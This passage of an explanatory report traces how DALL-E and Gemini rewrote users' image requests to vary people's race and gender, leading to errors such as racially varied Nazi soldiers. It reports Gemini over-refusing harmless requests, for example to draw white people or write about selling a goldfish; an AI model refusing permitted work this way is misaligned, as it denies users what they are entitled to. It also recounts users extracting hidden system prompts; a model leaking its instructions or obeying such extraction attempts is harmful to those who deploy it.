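3. Otherwise, pick a word for race, gender or both at random.
4. Add the chosen words to the end of the request and send it to the image model.

The table runs four requests through these steps. The random choices are invented, except that "black" matches Zhang's first result.

| Request | Describes a person? | States race and gender? | Text the image model receives |
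|---|---|---|---|
| "a bowl of fruit" | No | Not checked | "a bowl of fruit" |
| "a Black woman playing chess" | Yes | Yes | "a Black woman playing chess" |
| "a firefighter" | Yes | No | "a firefighter Asian female" |
| "a person holding a sign that says" | Yes | No | "a person holding a sign that says black" |

In the firefighter request, the added words only change who appears in the picture. In the sign request, "black" comes right after "says", so the model wrote it on the sign. The word seems to have affected the person too, since the woman holding the sign was Black.

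An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the main part of this to New Scientist, saying that if a request described a generic person without giving a race or gender, the system would tell DALL-E 2 to add them, "with weights based on the world's population". The rest is inference, including the list of possible words, their position at the end of the request and how the software recognised a person. The spokesperson's account suggests that the system added both race and gender, but two of Zhang's three signs showed only one. The model may have left a word off the sign, or the software may sometimes have added just one.

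The check for whether a request mentioned a person was also looser than OpenAI's description implies. On the day of the announcement, a Twitter user named Andy Baio tried the request "a sign that spells", which doesn't mention a person. He got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian", according to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022). The software had apparently added a word for a person to the request, and the model then drew the person as well as the sign.

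### DALL-E 3 rewrites the whole request

In October 2023 OpenAI was adding a new image model, DALL-E 3, to ChatGPT. When users asked the chatbot for an image, GPT-4, the language model behind it, wrote a longer description for the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that the people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's descriptions to include more varied people whenever a request left those traits open.

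A language model can put an added word next to the person it describes, which should prevent most accidents of the kind Zhang found. It can also describe each person in a scene differently. But OpenAI limited how much rewriting it did. When it scored versions of the system on how closely they followed its guidelines, new instructions for ChatGPT raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Also having another language model revise each description raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched without that extra step, citing speed and user experience, so it got about a fifth of the possible improvement. The scores are only meaningful in comparison with each other.

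Users soon got ChatGPT to repeat its instructions. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) considers the text genuine because language models are very good at repeating what they have been given, and because he knew of no leaked prompt that had turned out to be false. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* adds that different accounts received the same text, but OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

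These instructions required ChatGPT to state "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person". They exempted memes and the origins of fictional characters, and told ChatGPT to keep to the intent of the original request. Its choices were also supposed to be "grounded in reality", which might have limited the variety it added, but the only example given was that people in the same occupation should not all have the same gender or race. The rule did not address places or periods where such variety would be wrong.

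By December the rule had changed. Conitzer and Leben reproduce a version that Leben extracted that month, in which OpenAI told ChatGPT to use all possible descents "with EQUAL probability" and gave six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. If ChatGPT had chosen evenly from these six, a third of the people would have been white, because the list includes both "Caucasian" and "White", and nobody would have been East Asian. Equal probability also differed from the world population weights that OpenAI had described in 2022.

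Conitzer and Leben compare three targets for the share of pictured doctors who are Black. The share would be 20% if the five racial groups in the US census were shown equally, 14% if the pictures matched the US population, and 6% if they matched the medical profession. Which figure is right depends on whether the pictures should show the world as it is or as it ought to be, so better training data would not settle the question.

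### "Rich people" and "a group of rich people"

In January 2024 Conitzer discovered that OpenAI had removed the rule from ChatGPT's instructions. The company did not explain why. Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 that March and April for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and reported the results in *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024). When they asked for "a group of rich people", ChatGPT expanded the request into a paragraph about "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some diversity. When they asked for "rich people", the expanded description did not mention diversity and the images generally lacked it. Baum and Villasenor concluded that the words "a group of" seemed to trigger a diversity filter.

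A filter may not be needed to explain this, because "a diverse group of" is a common phrase in English and a language model expanding "a group of" might write it without any instruction. The samples were also small. Whatever the cause, including "a group of" in the request visibly changed the races of the people in the picture, even though the phrase doesn't refer to race.

Baum and Villasenor also generated 20 images of "a successful person". All 20 showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. ChatGPT's descriptions mentioned details such as a tailored suit and a view of the skyline, but not race, gender or age, so the image model supplied those three. This is good evidence that the model still had strong associations of its own, which appeared whenever the rewritten request left such details out.

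### What the added words changed

OpenAI's method took effect immediately and needed no new photos. There was also a reasonable case for varying the people in the pictures. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* points out that a chatbot often doesn't know who is using it or whom that user expects to see, so showing a range of people makes a suitable picture more likely.

The added words usually worked, too. Naik and Nushi wrote race and gender into their own requests. About 5% of DALL-E 2's images for "male childcare worker" still showed women, and at least 9% of those for "black mail carrier" showed white people. However, images tended to look less like real photos when the gender was unusual for the job.

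A race word can also change parts of the picture it was not meant to affect. OpenAI found that adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the park as well as his face. In another test, describing a guitarist as "Asian" tended to make the violinist beside him look Asian too. The image model associates each word with many features of a picture, and the rewriter cannot select only one.

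Offert and Phan criticize the 2022 technique mainly because it "did not fix the model but the user". They argue that OpenAI treated the request as what needed correcting, while whiteness remained the model's default. They call this a self-serving kind of anti-racism that coincided with DALL-E 2's commercial launch and concealed the problem. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford made a similar point to New Scientist, calling the technique "a sticking plaster".

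They were right about the mechanism. OpenAI's spokesperson described the same mechanism, and the Brookings images show what the later model did when no one specified race. The technique resembled a suppression fix, but it added words instead of blocking them. The claim about OpenAI's motives is harder to support, because a company might have done the same thing whether it only wanted to protect its sales or wanted to reduce harm before more people used the product.

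Offert and Phan also argue that the industry has come to see large image models as complete, or at least as harder to improve than their users. OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3 doesn't fit this well, because the company changed the model's training data to correct a problem caused by an earlier safety measure. It had filtered sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2, and the filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. For DALL-E 3 it relaxed the broadest filters and added narrower ones, which it says reduced the model's bias against generating women.

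The default person changed from usually male to usually female between the two models, but remained white. The filters may have contributed to this, although OpenAI has not shown how much. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) also found that DALL-E almost always drew more women than men. Rewritten requests or a change in the model could explain that result equally well.

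### When race is unstated but not open

The 2022 technique and the 2023 instructions both depended on whether a request stated a person's race. OpenAI needed to know whether the user had left race open, which isn't always the same as not mentioning it. A user who asks for "a firefighter" has done both. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a user had asked for a girl named Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewritten request gave her Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle-Eastern friends. The user hadn't wanted this, but nothing in the request ruled it out.

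Other requests imply people's race without naming it. *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt* describes a user's attempt to illustrate a story from their own childhood on a farm in the early 1990s. The rewritten request described a Hispanic boy with a South Asian mother, a Black father and a white younger brother. Such a family could exist through adoption or remarriage, but the user was asking for a particular family. If a rewriter picked each person's descent separately from five equally likely options, four relatives would all have the same descent on average once in 125 requests.

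A check for whether a prompt already states a person's race can also miss it. In July 2022, a user in the forum thread *DALLE* linked to images for "Mario as a real Italian man" in which the man's ethnicity had apparently changed. One set of images is weak evidence, but a check that looked for "white" or "Black" and not "Italian" would produce that result.

OpenAI caught some errors of this kind in testing. Early versions of the DALL-E 3 rewriter sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to things that weren't human. In one example, which described a palace built of potatoes and ruled by tiny potato kings, the rewriter added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. OpenAI called this "over-grounding" and said it occurred mainly in early versions.

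The potato kingdom request contained a clear clue that racial terms did not fit, because the citizens were vegetables. For the farm, the rewriter would have had to infer from "parents" and "younger brother" that the people were probably related by birth, and then describe their appearance to match. A date or a country can also limit how people in an image should look. Google's Gemini chatbot failed to account for this in February 2024, when it drew racially varied German soldiers from the Second World War.

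## February 2024: Gemini draws racially varied Nazis and Founding Fathers

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, its chatbot formerly known as Bard. Gemini passed each request to an image model called Imagen 2. According to an Associated Press report on TRT World, the researchers behind the original Imagen had decided against a public demonstration in 2022, partly because of concerns about "social and cultural exclusion and bias". The success of OpenAI's ChatGPT later put technology companies under more pressure to release such products. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people about three weeks after the feature launched.

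### The pictures that spread

The first complaints were about Gemini's images of ordinary present-day people. In the week of 19 February, a former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". The post included requests for images of a Swedish woman and an American woman, which seemed to have produced mostly or only women of colour. According to The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024), right-wing accounts took up the criticism and asked Gemini for images of historical figures.

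Gemini's images included a Black woman as one of the founders of the United States, and Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) quotes one request for "an image of a 1943 German Soldier". Quartz describes a user who asked for a pope and got a woman and a Black man. Another asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and got a female ruler and men of several races.

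*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduces a post by a user who reported that asking Gemini for more historical accuracy made its pictures of the Founding Fathers even less accurate.

Screenshots are weak evidence because they can leave out earlier messages that influenced the result. The Associated Press could not verify which requests had produced the images. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) originally linked to supposedly AI-generated pictures of Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau, then removed the links because the pictures were real.

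But journalists reproduced some of the errors. A reporter at The Verge got racially varied German soldiers from Gemini's mobile app. Another asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got pictures that included what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. When The Verge asked for the Founding Fathers, however, almost all the men in the pictures were white. Either the results varied between attempts or Google had already started to change them.

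### The pause and Google's explanation

Google said on Wednesday 21 February that showing a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep varying the people shown for "open ended prompts", such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust the system for historical prompts. On Thursday the company paused the generation of all images of people.

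On Friday Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published a longer explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). It names two faults. Google's tuning to make Gemini show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless requests.

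The following Monday, Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI division DeepMind, said that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly". On Tuesday 27 February, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) prints the whole memo, which also covers text responses. In one, Gemini had equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai promised structural changes, a better launch process and more testing.

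The pause was a suppression fix, like Facebook's shutdown of topic recommendations after the "primates" prompt. It stopped the errors immediately but also blocked every harmless picture of a person, including the dog walker.

### One request, step by step

Google has not published the procedure Gemini followed. If it resembled the one that users inferred for DALL-E 2, the request "a German soldier in 1943" would have gone through these steps:

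1. The request describes a person, so the software continues.
2. "German" is a nationality, so the software finds no race in the request.
3. It adds a description, for example "South Asian woman".
4. Imagen 2 receives "a South Asian woman as a German soldier in 1943" and draws her.

Every step works correctly here. The procedure treats race as open whenever the request does not mention it, but in this request the date and the army largely determine it. The same four steps give a good result for "a person walking a dog", which Raghavan also uses as an example, because nothing in that request indicates who the person is, and users around the world may expect different people.

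The table compares these requests with two others.

| Request | Names a race? | What the procedure would vary | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person walking a dog" | No | Race and gender | Race and gender |
| "a white veterinarian with a dog" | Yes | Gender | Gender |
| "a German soldier in 1943" | No | Race and gender | Very little, since nearly all were white men |
| "a US senator from the 1800s" | No | Race and gender | Very little, since all were men and only two were Black |

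A human illustrator who had been told to draw a variety of people would make an exception, without being asked, when a request implied who the people were. To apply that exception to the soldier, the illustrator has to connect "German" and "1943" with the army of Nazi Germany, know roughly who served in it, and realise that the client wants a soldier of that time. The illustrator must also understand that the instruction to vary people was never meant to override what the request implies.

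Ars Technica suggests that Google could tell Gemini not to add diversity to requests about history. That exception would correct the picture of the soldier, but it is crude. Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, who were both Black, served in the Senate in the 1870s, so a picture of a Black man could fit the request for a senator, but a picture of a Black woman could not. If the software added nothing to any historical request, the image model would rely on its own associations and might never draw a senator like Revels. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that the people at Google probably hadn't had the resources to do it in the time available.

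The exception also doesn't settle how to handle requests about the present. "An American woman" could be of any race, and a small batch of pictures can't represent the whole population. Suppose Gemini returns four pictures per request and picks each woman's descent at random from five equally likely groups, one of them white. Then 41% of batches will include no white woman (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A screenshot of one such batch would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a bias against white people. Ten in a row would, because chance alone would produce them only about once in 7,500 tries.

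### Refusing to draw white people

Gemini also turned down some requests that did name a race. In tests for Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, it declined to show a white person, saying this "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". It also declined to show a Black person, but offered pictures celebrating Black people's achievements and then showed Maya Angelou and Barack Obama, among others. It agreed to similar requests about Native Americans and Asians, but said it was "hesitant" when the request was about white people.

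Users' screenshots showed the same pattern with invented people. Gemini drew a Black family but not a white one, and Black and Hispanic scientists but not white ones. Replacing "white" with "Caucasian" or "European" made no difference.

This is over-refusal, which rewriting a request would not cause directly. If a rewriter had ignored the word "white", Gemini would have drawn someone else, but it drew nothing and gave a short lecture. Platformer attributes the refusals to rewriting, and the two could be connected. For example, an instruction to vary people may have conflicted with a request for a white family, and the chatbot may have declined because it couldn't satisfy both. But Raghavan lists the refusals as a separate fault, in which the model was "wrongly interpreting some very anodyne prompts as sensitive".

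He does not explain how this happened, or why it affected white people most. The model may have learned to treat the word "white" as a sign of racist intent. Image generators tend to draw white people by default, so a user who wants a white family can often ask for "a family", while a user who wants a Black family has to specify it. Harmless requests containing "white" might therefore be rare in the training data, while racist requests could contain either word.

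In an invented example, developers train a chatbot on 1,000 harmless requests and 100 that it should refuse.

| Word in the request | Harmless requests containing it | Requests to refuse containing it | Share it should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| white | 2 | 10 | 83% |

A model that relied on these words would usually draw the Black family and refuse to draw the white one, without being told to treat them differently. The same kind of imbalance led Jigsaw's classifiers to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse. Tuning could therefore produce this pattern by accident, but there is no public evidence that it did so in Gemini. A badly written instruction could have had the same effect.

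Raghavan's phrase "over time" is also unclear. A model's weights don't change after training unless its developers change them, so he presumably meant that Google's successive adjustments had made Gemini more cautious. He doesn't specify which adjustments, or whether Google made them before or after the launch. He says Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group".

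Gemini's own explanations are unreliable evidence of the cause. It replied to the user who wanted a white family that it could not "generate images that specify ethnicity or race", yet it drew the Black family, so the refusal didn't come from a general rule of that kind. Chatbots generate explanations the same way they generate any other text, and this one may only have sounded plausible.

### Why one repair would not fix both

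When a user wanted a picture of a white person, Gemini could fail in two ways. It might draw someone of another race if the request didn't mention race, and it might refuse if the request included the word "white". These faults had different triggers, but to the user they could look like a single policy.

They also need different fixes. Exempting historical subjects from the diversity tuning would correct the image of the German soldier but wouldn't help a user who wanted a picture of a white family. Training Gemini to accept harmless requests about race would help that user, though it wouldn't change how Gemini draws the soldier.

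Preventing inaccurate pictures could also make Gemini refuse more harmless requests. On the day of Google's first statement, The Verge found that the desktop version of Gemini refused to draw German soldiers, officials from the Nazi period or "an American president from the 1800s". It also refused to draw Vikings for one reporter but not for another. Google did not confirm that it had added these refusals as a temporary measure against inaccurate pictures. If it had, the measure would also have stopped a history teacher from getting an accurate picture of a president.

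### What Google confirmed and what it never published

Google confirmed that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, that the historical errors and refusals were unintended, and that the feature used Imagen 2. It published no hidden instructions, training examples or test results. Raghavan's word "tuning" could refer to changes in the model's weights, to written instructions or to both.

The best-known explanation of the mechanism came from users. Ars Technica reports that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into requests before sending them to the image model. An X user claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe this process, and Ars Technica judged the description consistent with how hidden instructions usually work. But a chatbot can invent a plausible description of itself. The evidence for the text leaked from ChatGPT was stronger because different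 user accounts had received the same wording. The Decoder writes only that Google "appears to use a similar mechanism" to OpenAI's.

For *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024), a Tom's Guide reporter asked ImageFX, another Google tool based on Imagen 2, for pictures of people in medieval England. The pictures were historically accurate. This is some independent evidence that the image model could draw such scenes correctly and that something in Gemini changed the request first. The article doesn't give the number of pictures, and ImageFX may have had settings of its own, so the test can't show which instruction or piece of tuning was responsible.

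John Carmack, a well-known programmer who works on AI, said companies should publish such instructions and filters. "I suspect many are actually ashamed," he wrote. Publishing them would have shown whether the text on X was real, but it would not have fully explained the refusals if they came from training.

### Similar pictures from Meta and Adobe

Meta's image generator had a similar problem. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (1 March 2024) reported on Imagine, Meta's tool in Instagram and Facebook. Asked for a group of popes, it drew Black popes. Many of its pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a racially mixed group. A request for people in American colonial times produced a group of Asian women, and every picture of "Professional American football players" showed women.

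In the last two results, unlike Gemini's German soldiers, the people within each picture were alike. Meta did not immediately comment, so the mechanism is a guess, but a rewriter that added one phrase, such as "Asian women", to the whole request would produce this. Over hundreds of requests, its pictures would include many kinds of people, so a company that checked only the overall mix could conclude that the feature worked. Ars Technica had noticed signs of inserted diversity when it tested Imagine in December 2023, two months before the Gemini scandal.

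On Instagram, Imagine also blocked requests containing certain words, including "Nazi" and "slave". This prevented some of the pictures that had embarrassed Google, but it would also have stopped a teacher from illustrating a lesson on slavery. On 4 March, PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) reported that Meta might have fixed the historical errors over the weekend.

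Adobe's image generator, Firefly, made similar mistakes. Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, reports that it drew Black soldiers in the German army of 1945, Black men and women at the American constitutional convention of 1787, and Black Vikings. When he asked for a comic book character who was an old white man, one of the four pictures was right. The others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Firefly had changed traits that the request stated outright, which is a more basic error than missing what a date implies.

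A customer had made almost the same complaint in May 2023, nine months before Gemini's failure. Adobe told Albergotti that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and acknowledged that the pictures were "inadvertently off base". The first part of this statement does not apply to the comic book complaint, since that character was neither photorealistic nor historical.

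### How far the three cases point to a shared cause

Meta trained its model on public images from Facebook and Instagram, while Adobe said it used stock, openly licensed and public domain images. Because the companies used different training data, a peculiarity of Google's data is an unlikely explanation. Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) found that Firefly had been trained partly on images from other companies' generators, so Adobe's data were less separate from its rivals' than it had implied. But image generators were known for drawing too many white people, so their images are unlikely to have taught Firefly to draw Black Vikings.

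Albergotti also uses the Adobe case against critics who blamed Google's politics. He writes that Adobe had never been a centre of employee activism as Google had. The comparison weakens the case that Google's culture was the only explanation. Political pressure may still have influenced all three companies, since each had reason to fear accusations of racism.

The most likely shared cause is the way companies tried to correct image models that drew too many white men. They used general measures that took too little account of what a request implied. Albergotti overstates the problem by calling the weakness "inherent in the architecture that powers generative AI". Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had refined its instructions through trial and error and mostly avoided such pictures with DALL-E 3, which relied on the same general technology. OpenAI's example is weaker evidence than it seems,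 though, because by January 2024 the company had removed the explicit diversity rule from ChatGPT's instructions.

These tests also can't show which product was worst, because the reporters used requests that had already failed in Gemini and published only a handful of results. Nobody measured how often each generator made the mistake on the same set of requests.

### Images of people return

In late February Hassabis said he hoped to have the feature back within a "couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). It took until August 2024, when Google's *New in Gemini* announced that Gemini would begin drawing people again with a new image model, Imagen 3. At first only paying subscribers and business customers could use the feature, and only in English. Gemini would not draw photorealistic, identifiable individuals,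 any minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

Google said it had made technical improvements, used better test sets and carried out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. In the announcement, Google gave no test results and did not explain how Gemini now determines when to vary the people in a picture. The new image model alone would not have solved that problem.

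Google let Gemini generate images of people again fairly soon, whereas the gorilla label was still off in Google Photos eight years after its removal. Keeping images of people off would have hurt the product much more. Few people search their albums for gorillas, but an image generator that can't draw people is of little use for stories, advertisements or lessons, and Google's competitors offered ones that could.

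## 2024: was Gemini's failure one of learning, instructions or testing?

Google never explained how it had tuned Gemini to vary the people in its pictures, or how the product got through testing. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called the company's account a "partial explanation". Some commentators blamed poor planning, and others blamed the politics of Google's staff. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, took the incident as a sign that companies can't reliably control what they build.

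### Planning for the last scandal

Margaret Mitchell, who had supported removing the gorilla label from Google Photos, argued in an essay for Time that Google had not planned for foreseeable uses of Gemini. She wrote that things go wrong when organisations "treat all use cases as one use case", and recommended that developers list the ways people will use or misuse a product, then work out a good response to each. Such a system might first determine whether a user wants a historical picture or a varied one.

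She thinks the team was right to recognise that an image generator might draw too many white people, and she infers that Gemini contained a "submodule" for showing darker skin tones. After the gorilla incident, a bias towards white people was a more obvious risk to Google's reputation than mistakes about context. mathbabe's *Google's mistake with Gemini* (2024) suggests the same motive, saying Google wanted to avoid the "pale male" problem of data sets dominated by white men.

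The failed requests were ordinary, which supports her diagnosis. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in the technology newsletter Stratechery, wrote that asking for groups such as Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case". A customer had also complained to Adobe about a similar fault nine months earlier.

Google may have tested Gemini but measured the wrong thing. In a hypothetical test of 100 requests, 95 leave race open and 5 ask for historical pictures. If testers count only how many results show varied people, a system that varies people's race in every picture scores 100. A better system, which does so for the 95 open requests and gets the 5 historical pictures right, scores 95.

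Mitchell is not a neutral observer, because Google fired her after she and her co-lead wrote a report warning about similar problems in language models. She also calls it a "guess" that the people best at foreseeing how the product would be used had too little power. There is some evidence that Google foresaw the problem and released the product anyway. Solana reports in *Google's Culture of Fear* that, according to people close to the project, the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch.

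### Google's politics

Critics had accused Google of letting its politics distort its work before Gemini. In 2017 James Damore, then a Google engineer, wrote a memo alleging "reverse discrimination" in the company's diversity programmes, as Phan recounts in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024), an opinion column, describes two reactions to Gemini. The more relaxed one is that Gemini "probably shows" what some people in Silicon Valley believe, and the other is that the whole internet has a subtler bias in the same direction.

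Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, first accused Google of distorting history because it feared criticism. Within a week, after seeing Gemini's text answers refuse to help promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish, he was blaming Google's culture instead. He called on Google to remove employees who used the company to pursue a political programme and the managers who had allowed it, including chief executive Sundar Pichai.

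Google's values clearly influenced its aims. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* quotes Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, as saying that Google's AI principles included designing image generation "to reflect our global user base". But those values don't explain the pictures of German soldiers, because an employee who cared about diversity would have had no obvious reason to want Black people in Nazi uniforms. Even Solana, who thinks Google's real offence was leaving out white people, reports that the team was most concerned about those pictures because they were offensive to people of colour.

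The refusals to draw white people fit the political explanation better because they were one-sided, although an imbalance in the training data could have had the same effect. The goldfish is harder to attribute to politics and looks more like general over-caution. The pictures also don't show which of Thompson's two motives applied, since a company might have added variety to every image either because it feared bad press or because it sincerely believed in diversity.

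### What developers can and can't control

Scott Alexander described a related weakness on his blog Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that OpenAI had penalised the chatbot in training for answers such as "I love racism". He expected this to make it less likely to say "I love sexism" too, but only up to a point. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a story-writing model to avoid violence and needed about 6,000 corrected examples to halve its failure rate.

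Alexander suggests that another 6,000 examples might halve the failure rate again. If that continued, a model that failed once in 100 attempts would need about 42,000 examples to fail less than once in 10,000, and about 144,000 to fail less than once in a billion.

He also warned that careless training could keep replacing one fault in a chatbot with another. Penalising unhelpful answers makes false ones more likely, and penalising false answers makes offensive ones more likely. Gemini's two faults seem to resemble this pattern, since pressure to show varied people may have led to inaccurate pictures, and pressure to be careful may have led to refusals.

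Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, applies this kind of argument to Google. He draws on a thread by Yishan Wong, Reddit's former chief executive, who argued that if Google had not intended the pictures, the problem was much bigger than it looked. Tom's Guide quotes Wong as saying that Google had given a language model instructions and got results that were "totally not at all what they predicted". MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* makes a broader claim, based partly on OpenAI's admission that it could not yet control AI far more intelligent than people. The Gemini incident is little evidence about such systems.

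Mowshowitz also gives reasons to doubt that Google was helpless. He finds it "very easy to predict" what would happen if a company added a diversity request to every image prompt regardless of context. He suggests that a better system could ask the language model how often to expect each kind of person in the scene, then adjust the prompt to match. He suspects he and one engineer could build a version in a day that worked about 99% of the time, but says reaching 99.99% without using much more computing power would be "incredibly hard".

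Small differences in accuracy matter because these products make so many images. Baum and Villasenor report that people were generating over 34 million AI images a day by December 2023. If a tenth of those raised a question about race, 99% accuracy would leave 34,000 wrong images a day, compared with 340 at 99.99%.

The incident is therefore better evidence about how companies behave than about what the technology allows. Google seems to have released Gemini without a safeguard that would have taken fairly little effort to add. Mowshowitz argues that this is still an alignment problem, because a technique helps only if companies use it, and companies in a hurry make avoidable mistakes. His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Google could not have taught Gemini the exception.

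### Did Gemini follow an instruction or learn the wrong rule?

We can call Gemini's failure goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal, only if we know what Google intended and how it taught the system. Raghavan, the Google executive who explained the failure, wrote that users who ask for football players should see a range of people, but those who ask for people "in particular cultural or historical contexts" should get an accurate response. He wrote this after the scandal, so the team's goal at launch may have been less precise.

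If a hidden instruction required Gemini to vary ethnicity in every picture of people, then Gemini followed it, and the fault lay with whoever wrote it. Silver took this view, writing that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed".

Suppose instead that Google tuned the system on requests that left people's race open, such as for footballers or dog walkers, and paired each with pictures of people of different races. At least two rules would fit those examples: "vary the people" and "vary the people unless the request implies who they are". If training produced the first rule, Gemini misgeneralised. This would also be goal misgeneralisation, a narrower term, because the system still produced skilful pictures, but of the wrong people.

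Solana, citing anonymous employees, describes a mixture of learning and instructions. Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it. Google had tuned that model on examples from another language model, which followed a several-page "preamble" of diversity instructions. A request for an auto mechanic could become several descriptions, including an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and a Native American one in a hard hat.

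In such a design, a picture of a Black Nazi could result from either the instructions or the learning. If the preamble made no exception for history, the examples would have included varied German soldiers, and the smaller model would have correctly learned to produce them. If the preamble did contain an exception, there may have been too few historical examples for the model to learn it. For example, if only 20 of 10,000 requests were historical, a model that added variety to every request would still match 99.8% of its examples.

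This account is consistent with Google's use of the word "tuning" and with the added phrases that users noticed. But Google has not confirmed it, and Solana's article is openly hostile to the company's diversity policies.

### The evidence that would decide

Some of Gemini's replies suggest that it was responding to hidden text as well as the user's request. Know Your Meme describes a user who asked for a picture of the people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor, an early computer chip company. Gemini declined but offered a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the request in the screenshot mentioned neither. In The Verge's report, reproduced on downes.ca, Gemini offered pictures "featuring diverse US senators from the 1800s" when the reporter had asked only for a senator.

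The Fairchild reply is the more revealing of the two because Gemini attributed the words to the user, as one would expect if software had inserted them into the user's message. Mowshowitz mentions a possible copy of Google's hidden prompt that misrepresented users' requests in this way, but doesn't vouch for it. But a model tuned to add such words itself might also attribute them to the user.

Google could settle the question with evidence of the following kinds.

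| Evidence | If the instruction was at fault | If the learning was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the hidden instruction or preamble | No exception for history | A clear exception for history |
| Historical requests in the training examples | Present, with varied people | Rare or missing |
| Results with the hidden instruction removed | The errors stop | The errors continue |
| Results with an exception added to the instruction | The errors mostly stop | The errors mostly continue |

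The last two tests work only if the finished product still used a written instruction. If Solana's sources are right, the preamble affected the smaller model through its training examples, so investigators would need both the preamble and those examples. Google has published none of this.

Even a complete record might not settle what caused the failure. A capable language model should interpret "vary ethnicity" as a person would and make sensible exceptions. If Gemini applied the instruction too literally, one could blame whoever wrote it for not listing the exceptions, or the earlier training for teaching the model to follow instructions that way.

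Misgeneralisation fits the refusals somewhat better than the pictures, because Google says the model wrongly treated harmless requests as sensitive. No one outside Google can show that goal misgeneralisation caused the pictures. The evidence for a failure of testing is much stronger. A few requests for pictures of German soldiers before the launch would probably have exposed the fault, so either Google didn't try them or it saw the results and went ahead.

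### How a person finds the exceptions

A newspaper columnist excerpted by OODA Loop argued that a human graphics editor would avoid Gemini's mistake automatically. The columnist added that it takes decades to become an adult who knows it is a good idea to diversify images of doctors, "but not of Nazis".

Such an adult can infer a rule's purpose, and from that its limits. If an editor tells an illustrator not to assume that everyone is white, the illustrator can guess that this is because pictures showing only white doctors suggest that nobody else belongs in medicine. An accurate picture of German soldiers in 1943 has no such effect, and adding Black soldiers would misrepresent who fought for the Nazis. The same reasoning applies to street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which Baum and Villasenor say should reflect the people typical of each city.

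A system tuned only on pictures of doctors and dog walkers has much less information about what the tuning is for, because those examples would fit many purposes. But Gemini's language model had learned from an enormous amount of other text, which must have included a good deal about Nazi Germany. Mowshowitz argues that the model had the necessary "common sense" and that Google overrode it. If he is right, the comparison with a human illustrator is unfair, because only the illustrator was free to use what they knew.

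### People overextend the rule too

People, too, sometimes fail to see where a rule about race stops applying. *Color blindness and interracial interaction* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments on white people who try to appear unprejudiced by not noticing race. In the first, white participants were good at sorting faces by race but understated how well they could do it. Black participants were about as fast and estimated their ability more accurately, according to ScienceBlog.

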